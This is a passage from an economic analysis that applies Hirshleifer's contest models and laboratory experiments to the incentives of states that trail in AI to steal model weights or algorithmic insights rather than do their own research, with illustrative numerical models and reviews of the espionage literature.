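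The two forms give different results when both sides' resources grow in proportion. Under the ratio form, multiplying both sides' resources by ten multiplies both payoffs by ten, so the ratio between the payoffs stays the same. Under the difference form, in a contest over the sides' own output with k = 0.04, resources of 100 and 20 lead to payoffs of about 42 and 25, while resources of 1,000 and 200 lead to payoffs of about 692 and 25. The richer side has five times its rival's resources in both cases, but its payoff goes from about 1.7 times its rival's, a smaller lead than it began with, to nearly 28 times.

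This happens because a given ratio becomes a larger difference as the numbers grow. In the first case the richer side spends about 33 on taking, 13 more than its rival. In the second it spends about 283, which is 83 more. Economists have criticized the difference form for how it behaves when the scale changes, and some have proposed modifications. But if this form describes the theft of AI technology, rapid growth in both sides' budgets would favour the leader even if the trailing state's budget grew by the same percentage.

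Under the difference form, one side may also give up. In Hirshleifer's example, two players compete for an outside prize that is worth 400 to the first and 100 to the second, with k = 0.04. The first spends 65.8, which gives it a 93.3% chance of winning and an expected net gain of 307.4. The second spends nothing and still has a 6.7% chance of winning, for an expected gain of 6.7. Matching the first player's effort would give the second an even chance, worth 50, but would require spending 65.8.

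If the prize were worth 100 to both players, neither would put in any effort. The first unit of effort would raise a player's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth about one unit, the same as the effort used. Peace is therefore possible, unlike under the ratio form.

A side does not necessarily surrender because it is poor. The players in Hirshleifer's example differ in how much they value the prize, and neither is short of resources. In the example with resources of 1,000 and 200, the poorer side puts all its resources into taking, although it gets only about 3.5% of the pool. Producing would be no better, because the poorer side would keep the same share of whatever it made. A state that can keep the results of its own research has a better alternative to taking and might give up sooner.

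Hirshleifer left open what happens when the two sides' valuations are closer together. In *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, Ewerhart (2021) solved the model and found that it always has exactly one equilibrium, which is one of four kinds. In peace, neither side makes an effort. In submission, only the stronger side does. In what he calls insurgency, the stronger side makes a fixed effort, while the weaker side does nothing some or most of the time and otherwise makes a larger effort than the stronger side. In war, both vary their efforts unpredictably.

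The stronger side here is the one that values the prize more, after adjusting for how costly and effective each side's effort is. A poor state could therefore be the stronger side if it wants the prize badly enough or has cheap and capable spies. In every case, the weaker side stays out of the contest at least some of the time. Insurgency is the most interesting case for espionage, because when a security team sees no attempts for months, its rival could have given up or could be saving its effort for a single large operation. But Ewerhart did not model espionage, and his players choose their efforts only once.

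Which form fits better may depend on what a state wants to steal. A state that makes no effort to obtain closely guarded model weights will presumably not get them, as in the ratio form. But a state with no spies can still learn some of the leader's algorithmic insights from published papers and engineers who change jobs, which resembles the difference form.

### The conditions and their counterparts in AI

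In the basic model both sides steal and guard, but in AI the trailing state mostly steals and the leader mostly guards, so the counterparts in the last column are approximate.

| Condition | Effect on the paradox | Possible counterpart in AI theft |
|---|---|---|
| High decisiveness and a large gap in resources | Reverses it, but only if m is above 3 | Luck matters little, so the side with somewhat more resources for hacking or security nearly always succeeds |
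| An outside prize far larger than both budgets | Removes it at m = 1 and can reverse it above that | Both governments treat leadership as worth almost any sum, and only chips, money and staff limit them |
| Complementary production | Weakens it | The two states depend on each other's research, components or materials |
| Aversion to risk, with some wealth outside the contest | Weakens it | Exposure or a failed operation would hurt the trailing state more than the leader |
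| The richer side is better at taking or guarding | Weakens it, and reverses it if the advantage is large | The leader's security is much better than the trailing state's hackers and spies |
| The poorer side is better at taking or guarding | Strengthens it, and may put the poorer side ahead | The trailing state has an experienced intelligence service and the leader's companies are careless |
| Success depends on the difference in effort, and both sides grow | Weakens it and can reverse it | Budgets for security and espionage rise by the same percentage, so the absolute gap widens |
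| Success depends on the difference in effort, and the prize is worth much less to one side | That side may stop competing | The trailing state relies on published research and makes no attempt to steal model weights |

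## Do people behave this way in experiments?

In laboratory experiments, poorer subjects have gained on richer ones much as Hirshleifer predicted. The most direct evidence is a 1998 experiment he ran with the economists Yvonne Durham and Vernon Smith. Later work on contest budgets suggests that wealth also changes how hard people fight, for a reason his model doesn't include.

### The direct test

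Durham and colleagues put people in pairs, gave each person an endowment and let them divide it between producing and taking. As in the basic model, what the two put into production determined their joint income, and what they put into taking determined how they split it. Some subjects kept the same partner throughout, while others got a new partner at random in every round. A summary in the Copyright Evidence database counts 24 experiments and 279 subjects. (That is an odd number for a design that pairs people, so the total may be slightly off or include someone who did not play.)

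Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, describe two of the results. Subjects produced less when the rules more strongly favoured taking. Under some rules, partners' incomes were also closer together than their endowments, which is the paradox of power. That this happened only under some rules fits the theory, in which the poorer side gains only if the contest is not too decisive.

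Under the ratio form with m = 1, the two partners' incomes have the same ratio as their efforts at taking. So if one partner starts with twice as much as the other and finishes with less than twice as much, the poorer partner must have put a larger share of his or her endowment into taking.

This pattern doesn't show why subjects behaved as they did. Poorer subjects might fight harder because they resent a bad draw, and richer ones might hold back out of fairness. Someone who ignored endowments and always put the same number of tokens into taking would also produce the pattern. The response to the rules is better evidence that subjects understood the incentive, since neither resentment nor fairness would obviously lead people to produce less when taking becomes more effective.

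Durham and colleagues also compared their subjects' choices with the Nash equilibrium and with the cooperative outcome, which gives the pair the largest joint income. The choices were overwhelmingly closer to the Nash equilibrium, but they tended to be somewhat more cooperative than it predicts.

This departure was larger among subjects who kept the same partner. It was also larger in the sixteenth round than over the experiment as a whole, although one might expect people to get closer to equilibrium as they learn a game. Partners also tended to depart from equilibrium in the same direction. Durham and colleagues took these results as a sign that some pairs were learning to cooperate.

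A little cooperation can help the poorer side a lot. With resources of 100 and 60 and m = 1, each side spends 40 units on taking in equilibrium and ends up with 40. If each spent only 20, both would end up with 60, which is what the poorer side would have under secure property.

Such restraint is fragile, because a side that raised its spending from 20 to its best reply of about 37 would gain about 7 units, while its partner would lose about 23. Restraint may also be harder to sustain in larger groups. In *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019) cite their earlier experiment with groups of three, in which keeping the same rivals made no difference to how hard people competed.

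### When some people guard and others steal

In the 1998 experiment, a single choice covered both stealing and guarding. John Carter and Charles Anderton separated the two in an experiment published in 2001, which makes it closer to the situation of a leader in AI and a state that wants its technology. As Duffy and Kim describe it, a defender first divided an endowment between production and defence. An attacker saw that choice and then divided an endowment between production and predation. When Carter and Anderton changed how effective predation was relative to defence, the amount of predation changed.

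In Duffy and Kim's experiment, groups of ten people played for 30 rounds. In each round, everyone chose to be a producer or a predator, and the producers also chose how much of their time to spend on defence. Predation was 3.4 times as effective as defence, in that the formula for dividing the output multiplied the predators' efforts by this number.

In the equilibrium of this game, 3.4/4.4, or about 77%, of people are predators, and producers spend about 77% of their time on defence. Predators and producers earn the same, so nobody gains by switching roles. Each person earns only about 5% of what they would if everyone produced full-time.

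The groups came fairly close to this outcome, but producers often spent too little time on defence, which drew too many people into predation. The problem shrank over the 30 rounds but didn't disappear. In a few rounds of one session, all ten people chose predation and nobody produced anything.

Duffy and Kim also asked subjects to forecast how many others would become predators and how much time producers would spend on defence. Most of the time, subjects chose the role and level of defence that were best given their own forecasts. They therefore seem to have had more trouble predicting other people than understanding the payoffs.

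In a second version, an eleventh person, who earned the same as a producer, set one level of defence for all producers before the others chose their roles. The level could be set in steps of ten percentage points, and 80% was the lowest at which producing always earned more than predation. At that level everyone should produce and keep about 20% of what full-time production would yield, around four times as much as without the eleventh person.

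The groups reached this outcome quickly and almost completely, and predation disappeared. Some of the people in charge tried lower levels of defence, hoping the others would produce anyway, but had little success.

Everyone in these groups started with the same endowment, so the experiment does not test whether the poor fight harder. It does cast doubt on whether the owner of something valuable will guard it as well as the model predicts. If a leader in AI underestimates how many rivals are trying to steal from it, theft will be more rewarding than in equilibrium.

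### Larger budgets and less fighting

In a working paper from Appalachian State University, Baik and colleagues asked how the size of a budget affects competition when nobody can produce. Three people competed for a prize of 180 tokens. Each could bid any part of a budget and kept the rest, but even the winner gave up their bid. Each person's chance of winning was their bid divided by the sum of all three bids, which is the ratio form with m = 1.

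In equilibrium, people who are indifferent to risk each bid 40 tokens in this game. The budget makes no difference as long as it is at least 40, because an extra token is worth the same to the bidder and adds the same chance of winning whether the bidder has 90 tokens or 540.

Students at the University of East Anglia played the game for 25 rounds. In each round, everyone in a session received a fresh budget of the same size. The budget was 90 tokens in the first treatment, 180 in the second and 540 in the third.

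| Treatment | Budget per round | Separate fixed payment | Average bid | Part of budget bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | none | 46.4 | 52% |
| Medium | 180 | none | 69.5 | 39% |
| High | 540 | none | 45.9 | 8% |
| Wealth | 180 | 360, once | 46.6 | 26% |

People bid 50% more when the budget rose from 90 to 180 tokens. At the 180-token budget, three rivals together bid about 209 tokens per round for a prize worth 180. When the budget rose to 540, bids fell back to their level at the 90-token budget.

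Baik and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is that people make mistakes. A larger budget allows larger mistakes, so average bids should rise with the budget. This could explain why bids rose when the budget increased from 90 to 180 tokens, but it predicts a further rise at 540.

The second is a wealth effect, in which winning the prize matters less to someone who already has a lot. To test it, the researchers added the Wealth treatment, in which subjects had 180 tokens per round to bid with and received another 360 that they could not bid. Their bids were about a third lower than in the Medium treatment, and almost the same as with a budget of 540. A smaller budget cannot explain the difference, because subjects could bid as much in the Wealth treatment as in the Medium treatment.

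Baik and colleagues show that risk aversion can produce this rise and fall. Extra money makes each token bid less painful to lose, which encourages bidding, but it also makes the prize less valuable, which discourages it. The first effect may be stronger when budgets are small and the second when they are large. In a 2017 analysis of 39 contest experiments, Chowdhury and Peter Moffatt found the same pattern. People exceeded the equilibrium bid by the most when the budget was moderate relative to the prize.

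The paper acknowledges a weakness in this explanation. Before the contest, subjects chose among gambles to measure their attitudes to risk, but their choices did not predict how much they bid. The fixed payment was also only £10.80, too little to make much difference to a student's overall wealth. Subjects may have judged the prize against what they had already earned that day, or the on-screen reminder of the payment after every round may have made winning seem less important. The result shows that money outside the contest can reduce fighting, but the reason is still fairly unclear.

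This mechanism differs from Hirshleifer's, which depends on the output that each side could gain or lose. Baik and colleagues' subjects had no output, and their bids changed where his reasoning, applied to this game, predicts no change. The share of the budget that people bid fell steadily as the budget grew, but it would also have fallen if everyone had bid exactly 40 whatever their budget.

The difference matters if the richer side gives the poorer side money. In the basic model, the gift doesn't change how much either side fights, provided both still produce. If there is a wealth effect and both sides already have plenty, the gift should make the recipient fight less.

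Evidence from outside the laboratory does not easily separate the two explanations. Baik and colleagues mention a 2004 study by Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti, which found that a lack of rain increased conflict in sub-Saharan Africa. Poorer people may have fought more because what they could win mattered more to them. But drought also makes farming less productive, which gives people a reason to fight in the basic model too.

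The wealth effect also depends on the prize staying the same as budgets grow. Baik and colleagues call this a crucial assumption. If governments and companies spend more on AI because they think leadership has become more valuable, larger budgets may not reduce the effort put into theft.

All three rivals in a group had the same budget, so this experiment can't show how a poor contestant behaves towards a rich one. Baik and colleagues suggested studying inequality next. Economists have done so in work such as Fallucchi, Ramalingam, Rockenbach and Waligora (2021), *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, and a 2024 experiment by Alexandra Baier, Sophia Seelos and Thomas Rittmannsberger that let subjects choose between guns and butter.

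### From students to states

The experiments make it more plausible that governments notice the incentive to take. Baik and colleagues' subjects earned an average of £13.41 for about an hour, and Duffy and Kim's had no experience of the game. If these people can work out when taking is worthwhile, a government with analysts and far more at stake probably can too. But unlike governments, the subjects were told the rules and the payoffs, and they could try again many times.

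Baik and colleagues' subjects also saw the total of the three bids after every round, and whether they had won. A state rarely knows how much a rival spends on espionage, and the victim of a theft may not discover it for years. This secrecy would make it harder for states to learn to cooperate. Two rival states resemble the fixed partners in the 1998 experiment because they face each other for decades, but a state can't easily reward restraint that it can't observe.

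Laboratory subjects have far fewer ways to retaliate than states do. A subject who lost tokens to a partner could retaliate only by taking more in the next round. A state can also impose sanctions, expel researchers or stop selling chips.

Each subject in the 1998 experiment also divided a single endowment, so every token not used for taking went into production. Governments usually fund intelligence services and research laboratories separately, so money cut from espionage may go to the army or back to the taxpayer. An intelligence service may also keep stealing technology because it has the staff to do it, even if research would bring more. The timing of budgets can matter too. Baik and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Curtis Price and Roman Sheremeta in which people fought harder when they received the budget for 20 rounds at the start than when they received a smaller budget each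 round.

The largest difference between these experiments and the theft of AI technology is that no subject could copy a rival's output while leaving the original in place.

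## Should a state that trails in AI copy the leader or do its own research?

When a state copies the leader's model weights, the leader can still use them, so the reasoning behind the paradox of power doesn't directly apply. In a simple model of copying, a state far behind the leader still has a stronger incentive to steal than one close behind, though for a different reason. This result holds only if the state can afford a serious operation and has the chips to use the stolen weights.

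### What copying changes

Copying can increase the two sides' total, whereas taking reduces it in the basic model. If the leader has a capability of 100 and the trailing state has 40, a successful copy could leave both with 100. The trailing state therefore gains whenever the copy is worth more than the cost of the operation, even without the three-to-one gap in wealth that the poorer side needed in the basic model at m = 1.

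Copying can still harm the leader, which keeps its technology but loses exclusive use of it. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2026) compiled 164 publicly disclosed cases of spying on American firms between 1995 and 2024. They estimate that within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and its spending on research and development were about 40% lower than they would have been without the theft. Firms that spies targeted unsuccessfully showed no such decline, which makes it more likely that the thefts caused the losses.

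An AI developer might lose less than this. Kao and Tadepalli found the revenue losses mainly in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a stolen technology stays valuable for a long time. AI developers spend heavily on research and replace their models often. The study also gives some reason to doubt that thieves gain what victims lose. China was the beneficiary in 80% of the cases, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that its exporters gained market share in the affected industries. (They are less sure of this result, because Chinese exports also rose in industries where the spying had failed.)

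A copy also gives the thief only part of what the leader has. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes AI capabilities as largely the product of computing power, data and algorithms. A thief still has to supply the computing power. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to superintelligence, claims that theft could let rivals close technological gaps quickly "at minimal cost". An earlier RAND report, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), more carefully says that stolen weights could, in some but not all cases, give a thief use of the full model for a tiny fraction of the training cost.

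The leader also has little to take from the trailing state, so its spending on protection gains it nothing from its rival. But a state that is short of chips, for example, may find ways to get more out of them that the leader would want to know about.

### An illustrative model

The model below is an illustration. Its numbers make the arithmetic easy and don't come from data.

The leader has a capability of A = 100. The trailing state has a budget B, which it divides between research, r, and theft, t. Each unit it spends on research gives it one unit of capability. An attempt at theft succeeds with probability

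t / (t + d)

where d = 30 measures the leader's protection. A state that spends 30 on theft therefore has an even chance. If the theft succeeds, the state has the leader's capability of 100. If it fails, the state has only what its own research produced. On average it ends up with

[t/(t + d)] × A + [d/(t + d)] × r

The probability follows the ratio form with m = 1, except that d is fixed. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a contest success function by Blavatsky (2004) that allows for a draw, as if a third contestant, "Nature", exerted constant effort. Here, the leader's protection corresponds to Nature's effort, and a draw means that the theft has failed.

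Suppose the state starts with its whole budget in research and moves one unit into theft. This raises its chance of success from zero to about 1/d, and success would raise its capability from B to A. The move therefore gains about (A − B)/d and costs one unit of research. It pays if

A − B > d

so the state should steal if it is behind by more than the leader's protection, which with these numbers means a budget below 70. Each further unit spent on theft adds less to the chance of success. But the state then has less research of its own for a copy to replace, so a successful theft is worth more. With constant returns to research, the balance between these two effects never changes sign, and the best choice is always to put everything into one activity.

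| Budget | Capability from research alone | Chance that all-out theft succeeds | Average capability from all-out theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40% | 40 |
| 40 | 40 | 57% | 57 |
| 60 | 60 | 67% | 67 |
| 80 | 80 | 73% | 73 |

The poorer states put a larger share of their budgets into taking, as in the paradox of power, but for a different reason. In the basic model, the poorer side leans towards taking partly because it bears less of the loss when the pool shrinks. Here there is no pool, but a poorer state gains more from a copy. The copy adds 80 units of capability to a state that would otherwise have 20, but only 20 units to one that would otherwise have 80. The state with 20 also gives up less by abandoning its own programme.

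These averages leave out a large risk. With a budget of 60, all-out theft gains less than 7 units on average and leaves the state with nothing one time in three. A cautious government would probably turn that down.

### Diminishing returns to research

Research probably has diminishing returns, since a laboratory tends to start with its most promising projects. Suppose research spending of r produces a capability of 10√r. A budget of 100 still produces a capability of 100, but the first units of spending now add much more than the last. The trailing state then does best by dividing its budget between research and copying, unless it is close to the leader.

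| Budget | Best share for theft | Average capability with the best mix | Capability from research alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 33 | 32 |
| 20 | 57% | 49 | 45 |
| 40 | 49% | 67 | 63 |
| 60 | 22% | 78 | 77 |
| 70 | 0% | 84 | 84 |

The best share of the budget to spend on theft falls from 57% at a budget of 20 to about half at 40, and reaches zero just below 67. The share is also lower for budgets under 20, because the square root in the formula makes the first few units of research extremely productive. This effect of the formula is weak evidence about real states.

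Even the best mix of theft and research beats research alone by only about 4 units at budgets of 20 and 40. An advantage that small depends heavily on the leader's protection, d. If d were 50 or more instead of 30, no state with a budget below 100 would gain from theft. With constant returns, a d of 50 would still leave theft worthwhile for every state with a budget below 50. The case for stealing therefore depends a lot on how good a state's own research would be, which governments may find as hard to judge as the leader's security.

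### The cost of a serious attempt

The formula t/(t + d) gives even a tiny operation a small chance of success. Real operations may have no chance without a minimum investment, for example in trained hackers or recruiting someone inside a company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of security, each matched to attackers of a certain capacity. If a laboratory's defences reliably stop everyone below a given capacity, a state that spends too little to reach that capacity gets nothing.

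Suppose that theft requires a fixed outlay of 15, that only spending beyond this improves the chance of success, and that research again has constant returns. All-out theft then gives an average capability of

100 × (B − 15) / (B + 15)

which is greater than B only for budgets between 25 and 60. At a budget of 20, the state has just 5 units left after the outlay and averages about 14, so it does better with research. At 40 it averages about 45 and should steal. At 60 the two choices are equal. The poorest states would gain most from a copy, yet they don't steal, because they can't pay for an attempt that is likely to work.

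The fixed cost of theft is probably higher for model weights, which a company can keep on a few secure servers, than for algorithmic insights. The experts that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated spying through human contacts as highly feasible for attackers at all five levels of capacity. A poor state may spend very little to learn algorithmic insights from an employee who talks freely at a conference.

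### Computing power that limits what a copy is worth

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) treats computing power as a main determinant of what each developer can achieve. A state with few chips that stole the leader's model weights might run the model only slowly or for a few users, and so would not match the leader's capability.

Suppose there is no fixed outlay, and the state has only enough computing power to use 60% of the leader's capability. A successful theft is then worth 60 instead of 100. With a budget of 40, all-out theft still succeeds 57% of the time, but it now gives an average of 34, while research gives 40. Theft is now better than research only if 60 − B > 30, which means the budget B must be below 30.

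Each of these limits on its own leaves some states with a reason to steal, but the two can combine to leave none. If theft requires a fixed outlay of 15 and the state can use 60% of the leader's capability, research is better at every budget. With the same outlay, theft would be better at some budgets only if the state could use at least 87% of that capability.

This suggests that export controls on chips could also reduce the incentive to steal weights. They might not reduce the incentive to steal methods, because a state with few chips has more reason to want ways to use them efficiently.

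### Stealing methods instead of a model

A stolen model replaces the state's own model, so a successful theft makes the research spending pointless. Algorithmic insights, by contrast, make research more productive. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer whose methods were two years out of date would need about eight times as much computing power as one with current methods.

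Suppose that a successful theft of insights doubles what each unit of research achieves, again with constant returns and d = 30. The first unit moved from research to theft adds about one thirtieth to the chance of success, and success is worth as much as the whole budget. Theft is therefore worthwhile only if the budget is above 30 units. A state with 20 units should do only research, one with 40 should spend about 6% on theft, and one with 50 about 9%.

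Contrary to the paradox of power, the better-funded state devotes a larger share of its budget to theft, because it has more research to improve. It still spends most of its budget on research, since stolen insights are useless without a research programme to apply them to.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that a leader may lose a substantial portion of its lead even to operations less ambitious than stealing its model weights.

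### Near rivals, middle powers and poor states

The table gives the average capability that each of three kinds of state would end up with under the model with constant returns, applied to the theft of weights.

| | Near rival (budget 80) | Middle power (budget 40) | Poor state (budget 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| Theft only, no limits | 73 | 57 | 25 |
| Theft only, fixed outlay of 15 | 68 | 45 | can't afford it |
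| Theft only, 60% of the leader's capability usable | 44 | 34 | 15 |
| Theft only, both limits | 41 | 27 | can't afford it |

The near rival should do its own research in every case. It may still want the leader's methods, because they would improve the large programme it is running anyway.

The middle power's best choice depends on what resources we assume it has. If it has plenty of chips and a capable intelligence service but a weak research base, it has the strongest reason of the three to try to steal model weights. If it has good researchers but few chips, it should not try to steal them.

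Theft looks less attractive for the poor state once the limits on it are considered. The state's chips may also limit it to much less than 60% of the leader's capability. If it could use only a fifth of that capability, all-out theft would give it an average of 5, half of what it could achieve through research.

A poor state can also try to steal an older AI model. Đozić, in *Gospodarska špijunaža* (Croatian for "economic espionage"), writes that weaker and middle-developed countries settle for older technology, which is less protected and so easier to obtain, while developed Western countries seek the newest. The model can produce this pattern. Suppose an older AI model has a capability of 60 and a protection of 10, and theft needs no fixed outlay. A state with a budget of 10 then gains an average capability of 30 by trying to steal the older AI model and 25 by trying to steal the newest.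 The two averages are equal at a budget of 20, and above that the newest AI model is the better target.

Evidence on which states spy on one another fits the limited versions of the model better than the simple one. William Akoto's *Who spies on whom?* (American University, 2024) summarises a study of state-sponsored cyber espionage for economic purposes. Akoto found that such espionage is less likely between two countries the more they differ in the complexity of the goods they produce. He argues that a country can make better use of secrets from an economy like its own.

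That is close to what the model predicts for insights, or for weights when computing power is scarce. But countries at a similar level also tend to compete for the same customers, which gives them another motive to spy on each other. And a measure based on a country's whole economy may be a poor guide to its position in AI, where a rich country can be far behind.

### Can a state exchange spies for researchers?

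The model assumes that a state can move units between research and theft. But governments usually fund the two separately, and in that case theft may not reduce research. A near rival with 80 units for research and a separate 10 for theft would succeed at theft a quarter of the time and average 85 instead of 80. So a state might steal even when it would be foolish to cut its research to do so.

This makes it hard to test the model by counting thefts. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), which describes games in which people played out an AI race, lists the theft of weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events across all the games. We can't tell from this whether the players gave up any research in order to steal. A player also risks much less by getting caught than a government does.

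A government may also steal to spend less. *Industrial espionage*, a briefing from the European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), points out that a state can spend the money it saves by stealing innovations on social and economic projects. In the model with constant returns, a capability of 40 costs 40 units through research, while all-out theft reaches 40 on average for 20 units. A government that only wanted to reach 40 could steal and spend the other 20 on hospitals, but it would be no closer to the leader than if it had done the research itself.

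Copying and research may compete for skilled people even when they have separate budgets. The economist Erik Meyersson, quoted by OODA Loop, says East German industrial espionage seems to "eat up" investment in research and development.

### Free models and the reason to steal

Some developers publish their models' weights. A state that can download a capable model for free has less to gain from stealing a better one or building its own from scratch.

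Suppose a free model has a capability of 80 and a middle power has a budget of 40. The free model gives it more than it could expect from either research alone (40) or all-out theft (57). Spending the whole budget on stealing the leader's model would still succeed 57% of the time but add only 20 units, for an average gain of about 11. Improving the free model is better if each unit of research adds more than about 0.29 units of capability, whereas without the free model each unit had to add more than 1.43 to beat theft. The free model therefore lowers the return on stealing by four fifths, but theft may still be the better way to gain the last 20 units if they are very hard to reach through research.

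A free model can leave a state with few chips no reason to steal the leader's model. If a free model has 80% of the leader's capability and the state can use only 60%, the free model gives it everything it can use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them, so the state can also learn methods from free weights.

The value of the free model depends on how close it is to the leader's, and the leader has little reason to publish its best work. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) model a race in which each developer cares about its position relative to its best rival. A developer that publishes its model gets help from outside contributors, but its rivals can learn from it too. The developer gains by publishing if it makes more progress as a result than its best rival does.

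Mladenovic and colleagues expect developers further down the ranking to have more reason to publish. To illustrate with invented numbers, a developer far behind the leader might gain 5 units from outside help while giving the leader only 1, whereas the leader might gain the same 5 while giving its closest rival 20. If they are right, the best free model will usually trail the best secret one, and some reason to steal will remain.

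A state can also wait for costs to fall. Pilz and colleagues report that training a model to classify images from ImageNet, a standard dataset, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Waiting suits a poor state that wants useful technology, but it doesn't help a rival that wants to be first.

### Absolute capability or relative position

If the leader's capability is fixed at 100, a state that wants the highest capability for itself makes the same choices as one that wants the smallest gap with the leader. Their choices differ if a successful theft also lowers the leader's capability by, say, 10 units, perhaps because the leader loses revenue and cuts its research. The state that cares only about its own capability still steals only if its budget is below 70, while the state that cares about the gap steals at any budget below 80 because it also benefits from the leader's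 loss.

First place may also be worth much more than a close second. Pilz and colleagues point out that when AI models compete directly, as in financial trading, the developer of the best model may get most of the benefit even if its advantage is small. If a near rival with a budget of 80 regards second place as worthless, it gains nothing from research, because it would still be second. Spending the whole budget on theft gives it a 73% chance of drawing level, so it should do that, the opposite of what the table recommends for it.

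This is the strongest reason to expect theft by states that are close behind. But a copy only brings a state level with the leader. To get ahead, the state needs a research programme that can understand what it stole and improve on it.

### Published models of espionage

Economists have modelled the choice between inventing and spying since at least the 1990s, mostly for firms. In *An Inquiry Into the Rationale for Economic Espionage*, Whitney and Gaisford (1999) concluded that a country that spies will typically gain, even when its target invests in counter-espionage. Its firms save costs, and the country gains a strategic advantage over competitors. This agrees with the simplest version of the illustration, in which most trailing states gain by stealing.

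The prediction that small programmes lean more towards theft has less support. In *Inventing or Spying?* (Cozzi, 2001), research workers can spend part of their time looking for one another's unfinished ideas instead of having their own, and the incentive to spy grows with the number of skilled workers. In a later model, from *Intellectual appropriability, product differentiation, and growth* (Cozzi and Spinesi, 2006), the fraction of labour spent on spying tends to stay constant as the population grows. These models describe workers within an economy, not rival states, but they resemble the case of stolen insights, where a larger research effort doesn't make theft less attractive.

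*Eavesdropping and Innovation* (Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus, 2022) models a situation closer to that of a trailing state. Firm A looks for a breakthrough that may turn out to be impossible. Firm B can't make the breakthrough itself, but it can develop a product from it if it finds out how. At the start, B pays for a chance to infiltrate A, and if it succeeds, it sees everything A learns. The first firm to finish the product takes the whole market.

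Firm A grows more pessimistic the longer it searches without success. It gives up when it thinks the probability that the breakthrough is possible has fallen to

k / (η × V)

where k is the cost of searching for a unit of time, η is the rate at which breakthroughs arrive if they are possible, and V is what a breakthrough would be worth to A. The possibility of a spy lowers V, because A may then have to race B to the market. If both firms develop products equally fast, have the same costs and don't mind waiting, certain infiltration halves V. A firm that would otherwise search until the probability fell to 10% then stops at 20%.

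When A stops earlier, B is less likely to find anything worth stealing, so spying is worth less to it. Chen and colleagues show that these effects lead to a single equilibrium with some research and some spying, as long as A would do some research if there were no spies. They also show that a larger reward for the final product can reduce innovation, because it attracts more spying. If the same is true of AI, a government that makes leading in AI more valuable may also increase the theft that discourages its own companies.

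This model covers a narrower question than the illustration does, because Firm B has no research of its own to give up and can only decide how much to spy. But it shows that a leader that expects theft may produce less to steal, which the illustration leaves out by fixing A at 100.

Other models also cast doubt on the idea that theft adds to total capability. *Cross-Country Economic Espionage and Investment in Research and Development* (Po-Lu Chen, 2016) models two firms in different countries and finds that espionage reduces what both invest in cutting their costs. In *Innovation or Imitation?* (Slivko and Theilen, 2011), each firm either does research or copies those that do. Depending on the conditions, all firms innovate, some innovate and others copy, or none innovates. The illustration excludes that last outcome by assuming that the leader's capability is always 100.

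In *Industrial cyberespionage in research and development races*, Stupak studies a race in which competitors can hack one another and finds that espionage can raise or lower total investment. In some circumstances, it even improves the final product.

Better protection also has uncertain effects. In the illustration, a higher d can only reduce theft, because the leader's research stays the same. But Grabiszewski and Minor (2019), in *Economic Espionage*, find that stronger counter-espionage may either increase domestic research and reduce foreign theft, or reduce domestic research and increase foreign theft.

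## What changes when the race continues and the leader responds?

A stolen copy brings a trailing state up to the leader's level at the time of the theft. In the one-period choice between research and theft, that was enough to catch up, because the leader's capability stayed at 100. A real leader keeps improving and may also react to the theft.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader starts at 100 and grows 50% a year, while the trailing state starts at 50. If the trailing state concentrates on research, it also grows 50% a year. If it concentrates on theft, it obtains a copy that takes it to 100 at once, but this diverts so much money and so many skilled people from research that it then grows only 10% a year.

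| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 150 | 225 | 337.5 |
| Trailing state that does research | 50 | 75 | 112.5 | 169 |
| Trailing state that steals once | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 |

The state that stole is ahead of the state that did research after two years but behind it after three. By then, the state that did research still has half of the leader's capability, as it did at the start, while the state that stole has 39%.

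The advantage of theft lasts for

T = ln(A/B) / ln(growth factor with research / growth factor after theft)

years, where A and B are the starting capabilities of the leader and the trailing state. Here that is ln 2 / ln(1.5/1.1), or about 2.2 years. For a state that started at 20 it would be 5.2 years, and for one that started at 80 less than nine months. States further behind therefore still have more reason to steal. The cut to research matters just as much. If the state that started at 50 could steal and still grow 40% a year, it would stay ahead of where research would have taken it for ten years.

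These figures are for a theft that succeeds. If it fails half the time, and failure leaves the state at 50 with its research already cut, theft is better on average for only 1.3 years.

A state could also steal again. If it obtained a new copy every two years, it would never fall below 54% of the leader's capability, so it would always be better off than if it relied on research. But every operation would have to succeed. If one failed, the state's capability would fall to 29% of the leader's by the time of the next attempt.

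### When a single theft decides the race

The years in which theft falls behind research don't matter if the race ends before then. Suppose the race ends suddenly, and the ratio form with m = 1 gives each side's chance of winning from its capability at that moment. If the race ends after one year, the trailing state has a 42% chance of winning if it stole and 33% if it did research. If it ends after three years, the chances are 28% with theft and 33% with research.

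Nobody knows in advance when such a race will end. If the probability of its ending is the same every year, theft gives the trailing state a better overall chance of winning than research does when that probability is above about 41%. Early theft is worth relatively more when the ending is more decisive. At m = 4, the trailing state has a 22% chance of winning after one year if it stole, compared with 6% if it did research.

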